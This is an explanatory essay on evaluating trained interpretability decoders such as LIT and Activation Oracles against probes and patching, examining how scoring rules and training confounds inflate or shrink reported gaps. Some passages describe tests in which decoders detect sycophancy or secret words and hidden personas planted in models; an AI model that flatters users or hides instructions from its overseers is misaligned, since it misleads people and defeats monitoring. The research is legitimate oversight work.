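# Fair baselines for interpretability methods that train a model

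## Probes, patching and trained decoders

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained machine learning model. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists repeatedly, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The intermediate numbers hold information about the text and about what the model is likely to write next, but people can't read them directly. Researchers have built tools that translate them into labels, scores or, more recently, English sentences.

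Some of the newer tools are themselves language models. A researcher fine-tunes one model (trains it further on specialised examples) to take in another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them in words. The papers that introduce these tools usually compare them with older methods that had far less training, or none, and usually report higher scores for the new tools. The fine-tuned model may score higher because it interprets the numbers better. It may also have practised the test format, learned the answer in its original training, or reconstructed the text that produced the numbers and answered from that. A fair baseline separates these causes, and designing one requires knowing exactly how each tool was built and trained.

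A test item from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) works as an example for every tool. A model, called the target model, reads the phrase "the World Cup winner Italy". A researcher then uses a tool to identify the country's currency from the numbers the model computed while reading. The right answer is the euro, which the phrase doesn't mention.

### Activations, layers and positions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word makes one token, the phrase about Italy fills five positions. The model assigns each token a starting vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer does two things. An attention step brings information into each position from the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then processes each position by itself. Both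 steps add their result to the existing vector. With h(ℓ) for the vectors after layer ℓ, the computation runs:

u(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = u(ℓ) + MLP(u(ℓ))

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main target model in the LatentQA experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the five-token phrase yields 160 activations. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the vectors at "World" contain nothing about Italy, while those at "Italy" can contain information about the whole phrase. Researchers who want to know about a subject therefore often use the activation at its last token.

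### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one activation and picks from a fixed list of answers:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation at "Italy", W is a matrix with one row per candidate currency, and b holds one constant per currency. Wh + b gives each currency a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With twenty candidate currencies and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 81,940 adjustable parameters.

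To train the probe, a researcher collects activations for other countries, labels each with the right currency, and adjusts W and b until the probe gives the right labels high probability. The probe starts with no information about currencies. It outputs a row number, and it has rows only for answers that someone listed in advance. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe of this kind for each layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took the list of possible answers from the training examples, so a probe could not predict a currency that appeared only in the test examples. Six of their twelve tasks had fewer than 40 data points, so three-fold cross-validation (train on two thirds, test on the remaining third, rotate) left at most 26 training examples for each probe on those tasks.

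A successful probe shows that a linear map can recover a property from an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the target model may still not use that property in its own computation.

### Patching

Language models can already answer questions about text in their prompt. Patching uses this ability by putting an activation in place of the text.

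For the Italian example, the researcher runs the target model on the phrase and stores the vector at "Italy" from some layer. The researcher then runs an unmodified copy of the same model on a new prompt, such as "The official currency of x", where x is a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the vector at x with the stored one, then has the copy continue generating text. The answer counts as correct if "euro" appears within the next 20 tokens.

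Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe any such set-up by five choices: the new prompt, the position in it that receives the vector, the model that runs it, the layer where the overwrite happens, and a function f that may transform the vector first. Some choices of f must be fitted, such as a linear map between two models of different sizes. The version that competes with trained decoders uses the identity function, f(h) = h, so nothing is fitted.

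The copy receives the vector but not the words "the World Cup winner" from the original context, so the answer has to come from the vector or from the copy's own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the overwrite can add information that the vector never held. For example, the vector at "Italy" might encode only which country it is, and the copy might supply the fact that its currency is the euro.

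Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, arrived at much the same method with a more general prompt. They repeated the placeholder five times, overwrote all five copies at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and had the model summarise the "message" at that spot. They also devised a way to estimate how much of the summary comes from the vector. For each word t of the output, they computed

relevancy(t) = P(t | prompt, earlier words, inserted vector) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

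Their example is the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may have supplied only the mountain's name, since the rest follows naturally from it. The subtraction would matter even more in the currency example, because "euro" is a fair guess after "The official currency of" even without the vector.

Patching can put a vector from halfway up the model into a layer near the bottom. That vector looks different from the ones the layer normally receives from the layer just below it. Barez and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the network received in training, and warn that the decoded text can lose or distort the vector's information. Pan and colleagues attribute patching's brittleness to the same mismatch and train a model to overcome it.

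### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Pan and colleagues use the name LatentQA for both the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and the dataset they built to teach that task. Their training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), produces a decoder, which takes activations and a question and answers in words. Other papers call such a model a verbalizer or an oracle.

The method needs activations with known descriptions, which most prompts don't provide. A model asked for the colour of the sky, for example, answers in its default style, which leaves little to describe. Pan and colleagues therefore put an instruction, called the control, before the ordinary user message, called the stimulus. The model's reply is called the completion. In one example from the dataset, the control asks for a brief sense of triumphant hubris, the stimulus comes from a user who hesitates to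 set ambitious goals, and the completion boasts of having easily surpassed the last goal.

The researchers wrote an initial list of controls by hand. OpenAI's o1-preview then proposed more, expanded each one into a short dialogue, and wrote question-answer pairs about it. Some pairs describe the instruction directly. Others require inference, such as how the model would talk about past difficulties (with superiority, as if overcoming them had been second nature). The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 built on goals, 3,359 on personas and 8,703 on extractive question answering, where the control contains a story or a fact and the questions are about it. The last group makes up just over half of the dataset, so a LIT decoder is trained extensively on extracting facts from activations before it is asked about Italy.

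Training on one example goes as follows:

1. The target model processes the dialogue, and the researchers record the activations at layer 15, typically around 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.
2. The decoder, which starts as an exact copy of the target model, receives a prompt made of dummy tokens followed by the question. At layer 0 the recorded activations replace those of the dummy tokens.
3. The decoder predicts the answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make the reference answer more probable.

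Step 3 uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. Pan and colleagues set the rank, the width of the thin matrices, to 32. With Llama-3-8B's dimensions, rank-32 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix have roughly 84 million trainable parameters, about a thousand times as many as the currency probe.

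Pan and colleagues chose the layers by training decoders for 25 combinations of reading and writing layer and keeping the one that scored best on a held-out set. They attribute the result to middle layers holding the richest meaning and to an early writing layer leaving the decoder more layers to process what it receives. The mismatch that affects patching is still present, but the decoder can adapt to it by training on 16,732 examples.

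The activations at the control's own tokens still contain the embeddings of those words, so a decoder with access to them could read "hubris" directly from its embedding. Pan and colleagues therefore mask the control for part of the data, giving the decoder only the activations from the stimulus, or from the stimulus and completion. These still carry information about the instruction because attention moved it there. But a third kind of training example supplies the activations of the control itself, and on those examples the decoder can do well by reading off the words of the prompt.

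The trained decoder can take the question "What is the currency of the country?" and the activations for "the World Cup winner Italy". Pan and colleagues report that none of the relational questions in this test appeared in the training data. The decoder receives activations for the whole phrase, whereas Ghandeharioun and colleagues' probes use a single vector.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, keep the basic design but train the decoder more broadly. They wanted one decoder that could handle any question about any number of activations from various layers. The prompt consists of the layer, one placeholder per activation, and then the question. For the Italian phrase, it could read "Layer 18: ? ? ? ? ? What is the currency of this country?"

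The activations enter differently too. LIT overwrites the vector at the placeholder, while an Activation Oracle adds to it, after the second layer of the decoder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a consistent scale. Karvonen and colleagues switched from LIT's overwriting to addition after overwriting made the placeholder vectors grow during training, by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second.

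About 1 million training examples, or 65 million tokens, come from three kinds of task:

- Context prediction supplies 600,000 examples. The decoder receives activations from a stretch of web text or chat logs and predicts the tokens just before or just after it. No one has to label anything, because the text itself contains the answer.
- Classification supplies 336,000, made from seven existing datasets by turning their labels into yes-or-no questions about sentiment, verb tense, the truth of a statement and so on.
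- The LatentQA dataset supplies 64,000. That is more than Pan and colleagues' own count, presumably because each dialogue carries several question-answer pairs.

For Qwen3-8B, an open model about the size of Llama-3-8B, the training took 10 hours on a single H100 GPU. Karvonen and colleagues again used LoRA, with rank 64 on all linear layers, which comes to about 175 million trainable parameters given the model's dimensions.

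Two parts of this mixture affect how to read later test results. Predicting the preceding tokens from activations directly trains the decoder to recover input text, and a decoder that can recover the text can answer many questions from it (a shortcut known as text inversion). The second part is one of the seven classification datasets, the collection of factual relations by Hernandez and colleagues, from which Pan and colleagues drew their test questions. An Activation Oracle may therefore have had more training on questions like the one about Italy's currency than a LIT decoder has.

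### What each tool consumes

The size of a probe's training set depends on the experiment. The probes in Patchscopes sometimes had a couple of dozen examples. Chen and colleagues had 9,500 available for probes that identify the state of objects in a text game. They varied the number used and found that SelfIE performed about as well as a probe trained on about 100 labelled examples.

Tuning also takes data and effort. Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers, and Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on one of their models. Patching can involve tuning too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran every pairing of source and target layer, and counted the method as correct at a source layer if any target layer produced the correct answer.

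| Tool | Labels | Training examples | Parameters trained | Prior knowledge of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The correct answer for each activation, for one property | From a couple of dozen to 9,500 in the experiments above | About 82,000 for twenty currencies | None of its own |
| Patching (Patchscopes, SelfIE) | None | None | None | Everything in the copied model |
| LIT decoder | Question-answer pairs by o1-preview | 16,732 | About 84 million (Llama-3-8B) | Everything in the copied model, plus what o1-preview put into the answers |
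| Activation Oracle | The LatentQA pairs, yes-or-no labels from seven datasets, and raw text | About 1 million | About 175 million (Qwen3-8B) | Everything in the copied model, plus what o1-preview put into the answers |

A linear probe is trained, though on far less data than a decoder, so "untrained baseline" properly describes only patching. Karvonen and colleagues use "untrained" this way when they call Patchscopes an untrained Activation Oracle. The probe is not simply a weaker decoder, because its few labels concern the exact property under test, and a LIT decoder gets no such labels for the currency question. The decoder, however, can draw on a language model's knowledge of countries and money. Giving the probe more labels would remove only one of these differences.

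## What the LatentQA comparison measured

Pan and colleagues compared LIT with linear probes and Patchscopes on six relations. Each item asks for one fact about a subject, such as Italy's currency, the sport an athlete plays, or the constellation that contains a star. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
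| Food from a country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
| Average | 38.2 | 32.2 | 70.4 |

Pan and colleagues report that LIT beats the probe by an average of 32.2 points and Patchscopes by 38.2. LIT beats Patchscopes on all six relations, but its lead over the probe is very uneven. That lead is 69 points on currencies and 64 on foods, which together account for more than two thirds of the total lead across the six relations. It averages 15 points over the other four, including athletes' positions, where the probe wins by almost 11.

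### The copied probe figures

Pan and colleagues copied the probe's scores from the Patchscopes paper instead of training their own probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had trained those probes on GPT-J. In this test, LIT and Patchscopes ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model. A probe's accuracy depends on how clearly the target model's vectors encode the fact, so part of the 32.2-point gap may come from the difference between the two target models.

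The test items also differed. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J could produce within 20 tokens of a prompt, and a filter based on another model's knowledge selects different facts. They averaged the probe's accuracy over every layer of GPT-J, while Pan and colleagues averaged LIT's over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. The choice of layers matters for probes because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues report in their conference slides, patching always beat probing in early layers, but probing could do better in later layers when a relation had few possible answers and a linear map could separate them easily.

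The probe can't output answers missing from its training examples, which may explain its worst scores. Many countries have a currency or a dish that no other country shares, while athletes' positions come from a short list that recurs throughout the training data. The amount of data probably mattered too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, rebuilt the six test sets and got between 864 and 1,344 examples for the sport, position and company relations, but only 176 for constellations, 128 for currencies and 36 for foods. The probe scored above 50% on the three large sets and below 20% on the three small ones. The original sets had different sizes (1,453 examples across all twelve of Ghandeharioun's tasks), so these counts only roughly indicate how much data the probes had.

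Copying one baseline's results and rerunning the other also reversed their ranking. On GPT-J, Patchscopes averaged 52.5% over the same six relations, 14 points above the probe, but in the LatentQA table it is 6 points below the probe. A reader of that table alone would conclude that a trained probe usually beats untrained patching. In the experiment that ran both on one model, patching beat the probe on four of the six relations.

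The error margins are a smaller problem. Pan and colleagues describe the margins in their table as 99% confidence intervals, but the probe's margins are exactly the standard deviations reported in the Patchscopes paper. A standard deviation doesn't show how precisely an experiment has estimated an average.

Pan and colleagues left out a seventh factual relation, the CEOs of companies, because several answers had gone out of date. This may have helped the probe, because its copied score on that relation was 5.0% and would have lowered its average.

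Li and colleagues compared a probe with LIT on the same target model, using a different task. They taught the target model facts about 200 invented people, such as each person's favourite food, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The model underneath the LIT decoder learned the same kind of facts. They trained the probe on activations for 160 of the people and tested every method on the other 40. Averaged over six attributes, the probe scored 25%, LIT 24% and Patchscopes 35%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that extra training on particular tasks consistently failed to make a decoder outperform simple linear probes. Neither experiment used the six relations, so neither gives a corrected figure for the probe, but they give reason to doubt that LIT would keep a 32-point lead over a probe with enough labels from the target model.

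### How the scoring rule moves Patchscopes

Patchscopes' any-layer rule accepts a correct answer from any target layer, so the method gets 32 attempts per source layer on a 32-layer model, compared with one for a LIT decoder.

Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal. If each attempt had an independent chance p of containing the answer, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

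If p is only 3%, this comes to 62%. Outputs from neighbouring layers probably resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but the scoring still rewards guessing. Li and colleagues found a likely case of this when they shuffled the attributes of invented people so that names gave no hint of the answer. Patchscopes still named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time, compared with 8% and 1% for LIT. Li and colleagues suggest that sports and board games have so few plausible answers that one of many outputs is likely to be right by chance.

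Li and colleagues also reran both methods on the six relations, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder. Their percentages show how far the rule and the choice of layers can move the baseline:

| Method and rule | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Company | Constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, layer 15 into the first layer | 11 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
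| Patchscopes, source layers 1–15, any target layer | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| The same, with jobs run one after another | 40 | 27 | 55 | 86 | 45 | 38 | 49 |
| LIT, layer 15 | 78 | 30 | 68 | 83 | 66 | 42 | 61 |
| LIT, source layers 1–15 | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |

With one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes scores between 6% and 16%. When the researchers average over source layers and accept an answer from any target layer, it scores between 21% and 73%. LIT's scores barely change when they replace layer 15 with an average over 15 layers, except on foods, where the 15-point change is about five questions.

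For the third row, Li and colleagues ran the released code in sequence, whereas they had originally run the Patchscopes jobs in parallel on several GPUs. The average rose by 11 points, although the change should have made no difference. They attribute the rise to non-determinism (identical settings giving different outputs). Patchscopes then scored slightly higher than LIT on athletes' sports.

LIT's lead over Patchscopes can therefore be 52, 26 or 15 points on the same model and questions. The 52-point lead does not isolate the effect of the any-layer rule, because the top two rows differ in source layers as well as target layers. It also puts Patchscopes at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues tuned the route from layer 15 to the first layer for trained decoders, and an untrained copy has not been adapted to it. To get a single-attempt score for Patchscopes, a researcher should choose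 its best pair of layers on separate examples and then test only that pair.

The any-layer rule suited its original purpose. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know whether the rest of the model's computation could extract a fact from a vector at all, and success at one layer is some evidence that it can. But someone who uses Patchscopes because they don't know the answer gets 32 outputs and has no way to tell which is correct.

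Pan and colleagues refer readers to the Patchscopes paper for the details of their own Patchscopes run. Their average of 32% is close to the 38% that Li and colleagues got under the any-layer rule and far above 10%, so they probably used that rule too. If so, the rule raised the baseline's score, and giving Patchscopes a single attempt would have widened the published gap.

### Identifying a hidden persona

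Pan and colleagues' second reading test put the answer in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before a conversation and that the user doesn't see. The prompt told the target model to pretend to be a particular person or character, and the model then replied to ordinary requests. The LIT decoder received activations only from the user's message and answered questions about the assistant, such as what its persona was. GPT-4 read these answers and picked one name from a list of 25. An easy list mixed fictional characters, scientists and political figures, and a hard list had only scientists.

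LIT was compared with SelfIE and GPT-4. SelfIE involves no training, but it received activations and went through the same matching step as LIT. GPT-4 received the whole visible conversation, including the model's replies, but no activations. When a method picked the wrong name, it received another conversation as evidence.

LIT beat GPT-4 by 18.7 points on the hard list and 2.7 on the easy one, and it beat SelfIE by 77.3 and 76 points. Each persona on a list of 25 counts for 4 points, so LIT's lead over GPT-4 on the easy list is less than one persona. In a repeat with Gemma-3-4b-it as the target, LIT again did best, scoring 90% on the easy list and 80% on the hard one, against 76% on both for prompting, and 24% and 16% for SelfIE. This time, LIT's lead over prompting was larger on the easy list.

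Neither rival method had been fine-tuned for the task. LIT's training set included thousands of examples built on personas, and many of its examples had the same form as the test, with the instruction hidden from the decoder. Pan and colleagues kept the test personas out of the training data, so the decoder couldn't have memorised them, but it had still been trained on the test's format. SelfIE had a further disadvantage because Chen and colleagues had developed it on a model with 70 billion parameters, and this comparison used one with 8 billion. Karvonen and colleagues criticise earlier work on trained decoders more broadly, because researchers had mostly tested them on tasks close to their training tasks and had not studied how they did on practical tasks where other methods could compete.

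Training on the LatentQA data is not enough to produce LIT's scores. When Pan and colleagues repeated the test with smaller Llama models, LIT identified 30% of the easy personas and 12% of the hard ones at 1 billion parameters, compared with 100% and 92% at 8 billion. The target model and the decoder were both smaller, so the drop could come from a decoder that read less accurately or from a target that represented its persona less clearly.

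The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative about activations, because GPT-4 lacked information that the decoder had. In one example, the target had a hidden instruction to play Claude Shannon, and its replies hinted at a codebreaker. The text fitted Alan Turing just as well, and GPT-4 couldn't tell the two apart, while the decoder gave more specific information about Shannon. The activations at the user's message evidently carry traces of the hidden instruction. However, they may carry little more than the name in it, and GPT-4 was not trained to spot the faint stylistic clues that a persona leaves in ordinary replies.

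Pan and colleagues left linear probes out of this test because a probe must be trained on a list of personas chosen in advance. That is a real limit on probes, and a probe trained on the 25 names would have had examples of personas that were not in LIT's training data. But GPT-4 had the list of names when it matched the decoder's answers, so the test still ended in a choice among known options. A 25-way probe could have shown how much persona information a linear map can recover from the same activations.

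### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline can be fair for one claim and unfair for another. Suppose S(M, A, T, K, R) is a tool's accuracy, where M stands for the target model and test items, A for the information the tool receives, T for its training, K for its prior knowledge and R for the scoring rule. To find out what some part of the training contributes, a researcher needs the difference

S(M, A, T, K, R) − S(M, A, T′, K, R)

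where T′ is the same training without that part. A baseline is fair for a claim if it matches the tool in everything that could affect the score, apart from the thing the claim is about. The comparison between LIT and the copied probe changes all five terms at once. The decoder reads a whole phrase and writes up to 20 tokens on one model, while the probe reads a single vector and picks its top label on another. No calculation can divide the 32.2 points among those differences.

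The easiest claim to test is that one tool scores higher than another. Because this claim is about finished tools, they can differ in training and knowledge, as they would in use. But they need the same target model, questions and scoring rule, and each needs competent tuning. LIT's comparison with Patchscopes meets most of these conditions. LIT also led on average in Li and colleagues' rerun, although the size of its lead depended heavily on the scoring. LIT's comparison with the probe doesn't meet the first condition, because the probe ran on a different model.

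Testing whether training helps requires comparing the same decoder before and after training, with the same inputs and number of attempts. Patchscopes comes close to the "before" case because it uses an untrained copy of the model. In the rerun that gave each method a single source layer and a single attempt, LIT scored 61% and Patchscopes 10%, which is strong evidence that training makes a decoder work better under those conditions. But training teaches the decoder to accept vectors from an unfamiliar layer, to answer questions briefly and to extract facts, and a comparison with an untrained copy can't show which of these produced the gain.

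The claim that the decoder reads the target's internal state is much stronger. To support it, a test has to rule out that the decoder recognises the subject and supplies the rest from its own memory. No baseline in the table of relations does this, because none has the decoder's knowledge and training without the activations. The persona test provides better evidence, because the decoder couldn't have known from general knowledge which scientist the target was imitating.

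### Do the gaps overstate how well LIT reads?

The case that the LatentQA comparison overstates LIT's ability to read activations has four premises:

1. LIT and its baselines differed in ways other than how they read activations.
2. Some of those differences favoured LIT.
3. The differences that favoured LIT outweighed the ones that favoured the baselines.
4. Pan and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence of how well LIT reads activations.

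If all four hold, LIT reads activations less well, relative to its rivals, than the published numbers suggest.

The methods differed in other ways too, but Pan and colleagues have a good answer to the suggestion that they set up the test to favor their own decoder. The probe had labels for the exact relation under test, which the decoder lacked, and Patchscopes probably had 32 attempts at each question. An unequal comparison can understate a tool's performance as easily as overstate it, so these differences only make the size of the gap uncertain.

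Some differences in the comparison may have favoured LIT. The LatentQA paper's best reply is that none of the relational questions appeared in the training data. The paper also acknowledges that the decoder answers new questions by drawing on its "language prior", the knowledge it had as a language model. That knowledge is useful to someone who wants correct answers, and is a confound only when the claim is that the decoder reads information from the activations. Training on short answers is harder to defend as part of the method. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-tuned models often exceed the 20-token limit before they reach the answer, while a decoder trained on LatentQA data answers more directly. This gives LIT an advantage over any wordier method, regardless of how much information either one gets from the activations.

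The scoring rule probably favoured Patchscopes, so LIT's published 38.2-point lead over it may well understate the benefit of training for a decoder that gets one attempt. The available evidence suggests that LIT's 32.2-point lead over the probe overstates the benefit. The probe scored worst on relations with few examples and many possible answers, and those relations produced most of LIT's lead. Task-specific labels help a probe less when there are so few of them that the right answer may be missing from the list. Only a probe trained on Llama-3-8B, with enough examples to cover the answers, could show how much of the 32.2 points would remain.

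The last premise is about the comparison's purpose. Pan and colleagues say the result against Patchscopes shows "the value of training on LATENTQA data", and an untrained method is a sensible baseline for showing that. They draw a similarly modest conclusion from the probe, that a more capable model does the task better than a less capable one. If they had claimed nothing more, the charge of overstatement would mostly apply to readers who took the gaps to mean something else.

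The LatentQA paper's abstract describes the tests as a way to validate the decoder's fidelity, and its discussion of limitations argues that a decoder that made up its answers could not perform competitively on the reading tasks. The relational test can't support that argument, because its answers are ordinary facts that a language model already knows. Li and colleagues found that Llama, given only the text and the question and no activations, matched LIT's average of 64%. The persona test is better evidence that LIT reads something from the activations, but LIT's 76-point and 77-point leads over SelfIE don't measure how much better it reads them, because only LIT was trained for the task.

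## What training adds by itself

A fine-tuned decoder can learn to accept unfamiliar vectors, answer briefly and extract facts. It can also learn which answers are common. Any of these can raise its score above an untrained copy's.

A decoder reads activations to the extent that its correct answers depend on them. If a researcher replaces the vectors for "the World Cup winner Italy" with vectors for a phrase about Japan, the decoder's answer about the country's currency should change from the euro to the yen. Training can improve a decoder's format, or its guesses about common answers, without making its answers depend on the activations.

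### Format, guesses, compatibility and extraction

An untrained copy can lose points for wordiness, but answer format can also lower a trained decoder's score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to please the user. An Activation Oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to every question. But the margin between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83 (the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance). The output therefore contained much of the information, but scoring only the yes-or-no answer discarded it.

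Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether four oracles could find a secret word that fine-tuning had put into a model. Every oracle was more accurate when the researchers used it to score a list of candidate words than when it wrote its answer freely. Both methods used the same decoder and activations, but the list also narrowed down the possible answers.

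Training also teaches a decoder which answers to expect. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained small adapters that transform a vector before it enters a frozen language model. One type multiplies the vector by a single number and adds a fixed vector, called the bias:

f(h) = αh + b

When h was zero, only b remained, so the model received nothing from the target, but it still wrote fluent descriptions. It described "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" with an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, and an assistant listing options with one trained on labels from a chat model. These outputs follow the training data, so some of them will score well on a test set that resembles it.

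Compatibility between layers is more mechanical. Pepper and colleagues note that untrained patching works only within a narrow range of vector lengths, and that outside this range the model still produces plausible descriptions, but they are unrelated to the vector. Where the vector is inserted also matters. On Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues got scores 1 to 11% lower when they inserted vectors after the first layer instead of the second.

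Papers on trained decoders are usually about extraction, a skill that training can damage. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without stating it. They then trained oracles on activations from different models and asked each oracle for the word. For the copies trained only on this game, oracles recovered the word 94% of the time when trained on the original model, 71% when trained on a copy with a different secret, and 35% when trained on a copy with the same secret. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. A plausible explanation is that a signal present in every training example never helps to predict the answer, so the decoder learns to ignore it.

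Of the four effects, only extraction makes a decoder better at reading activations. Improved compatibility also makes correct answers depend on the activations, but a simple fitted map might achieve it without teaching the decoder to interpret anything. Format and learned guesses would raise the score even if every question came with the same vector, so they don't count as reading.

### Right answers from blank input

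Suppose a test asks for the currencies of 100 countries, 20 of which use the euro. A trained decoder that always answers "the euro" scores 20%, even with blank activations. If an untrained copy never finishes an answer in time, it scores zero. The headline gap (the trained decoder's score minus its baseline's) is then 20 points, although the decoder reads no information from the activations.

Four measurements can reveal this. Let S₁ be the trained decoder's score and S₀ the untrained copy's, with v for real activations and ∅ for none. Then

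S₁(v) − S₀(v) = [S₁(∅) − S₀(∅)] + {[S₁(v) − S₁(∅)] − [S₀(v) − S₀(∅)]}

The term in square brackets right after the equals sign is the gain that remains without activations. The term in braces is the increase in how much the score depends on activations. It is zero for the decoder that always answers "the euro". If a better decoder scored 70% with activations and 20% without them, and the copy scored 10% and 0%, the 60-point gap would split into 20 points for the first term and 40 for the second.

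Even the 40 points could partly reflect answer format. The untrained copy may extract the right currency but mention it too late to count. Training it to answer briefly would raise its score with activations and barely change its score without them, so the improvement would count as reading activations. Comparing the probability each model assigns to every candidate currency removes most of this problem.

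*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a real case of lucky guessing. A natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The researchers applied the method to fine-tuned models, each associated with a particular word, and counted how often that word appeared in descriptions of its own model and of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different word. Much of the method's high score on the "book" model therefore came from its tendency to write "book" for any model. Most other words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong models, so their scores are better evidence that the method was reading the activations.

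A fixed set of guesses can also score badly. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a test in which an oracle received a target model's activations on arithmetic problems, taken before the model had written any of the answer. The oracle produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was, and these guesses scored badly because the right answers varied so much.

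### The Activation Oracle ablations

Karvonen and colleagues compared four versions of their decoder: an untrained copy, one trained only on the LatentQA data, one also trained on yes-or-no classification tasks, and one trained on the full mixture, which added context prediction. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture scored highest in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. On facts about invented people, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% for the untrained copy to about 14% for the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, with no clear difference between training mixtures.

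All four versions receive activations, so these comparisons show what more training data adds but not how much of the gain comes from reading the activations. In the test on invented people, often only three to five people out of 100 shared a given answer. A decoder that always gave one such answer would gain only a few points, but it could gain more on attributes with fewer possible values, such as sports.

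The untrained copies scored near chance on the classification tests. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this probably reflects sensitivity to prompt formatting rather than a basic inability to do the task. They also expected the full mixture to beat the version trained only on LatentQA data, which contains no classification tasks. The test questions had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a decoder without activations should score about 50%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with the same procedure, scored 92.5% on identifying languages, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular and plural subjects, none of which were in the training data. Scores that far above 50% are good evidence that the trained decoder uses the activations, but the untrained copy's score is much weaker evidence that it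 can't use them.

Adding a dataset also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a further comparison on Qwen3-8B with the number of examples fixed at 400,000. They trained one decoder only on LatentQA and classification data, and another on a smaller version of the full mixture, in which context prediction made up 60% of the examples. The second decoder did better on most measures, even though it had only about 160,000 labelled questions. The decoder trained on the full mixture of a million examples did best overall.

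This pair comes close to a matched-training control, a baseline that gets the same training as the decoder except for one ingredient. The two decoders were trained on equal numbers of examples, but the second was trained to predict many more tokens. A classification answer is usually a single word, while a context-prediction example requires predicting at least ten tokens on average. The result could therefore be due to variety, the amount of text, or both.

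*Building Better Activation Oracles* instead held total training constant at 50 million tokens. Replacing the LatentQA data with questions about the target model's own reasoning raised the score on the paper's set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Replacing web text with the target model's own output in the prediction task raised it less, to 0.274.

Narrowly trained baselines need careful tuning. When trained only on LatentQA data, Karvonen and colleagues' decoder for Gemma-2-9B scored 91% on inferring a user's gender at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best. The decoder trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to learning rate. The narrow decoder's score on a secret-word test rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received one well-chosen activation instead of the whole sequence. If both decoders use settings that suit the broader one, the comparison will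 overstate the benefit of training on the full mixture.

### Baselines between no training and full fine-tuning

A researcher can add the ingredients of training gradually and see when the score rises. The easiest step is to improve the prompt, which isolates the effect of wording because nothing else changes. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of their secret-keeping tests and kept the one that did better on validation data, so an untrained copy should also get at least two prompts.

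Prompts can change scores a lot without improving reading. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompts that told an untrained copy to rely only on information from the context. On questions about gender, two of them raised Llama3-8B's score from 0% to exactly 50%. Gong and colleagues report averaging results over both orders of the two answer options, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The prompts may only have replaced one fixed answer pattern with another. On the same task, two of the prompts lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 35% to 2%.

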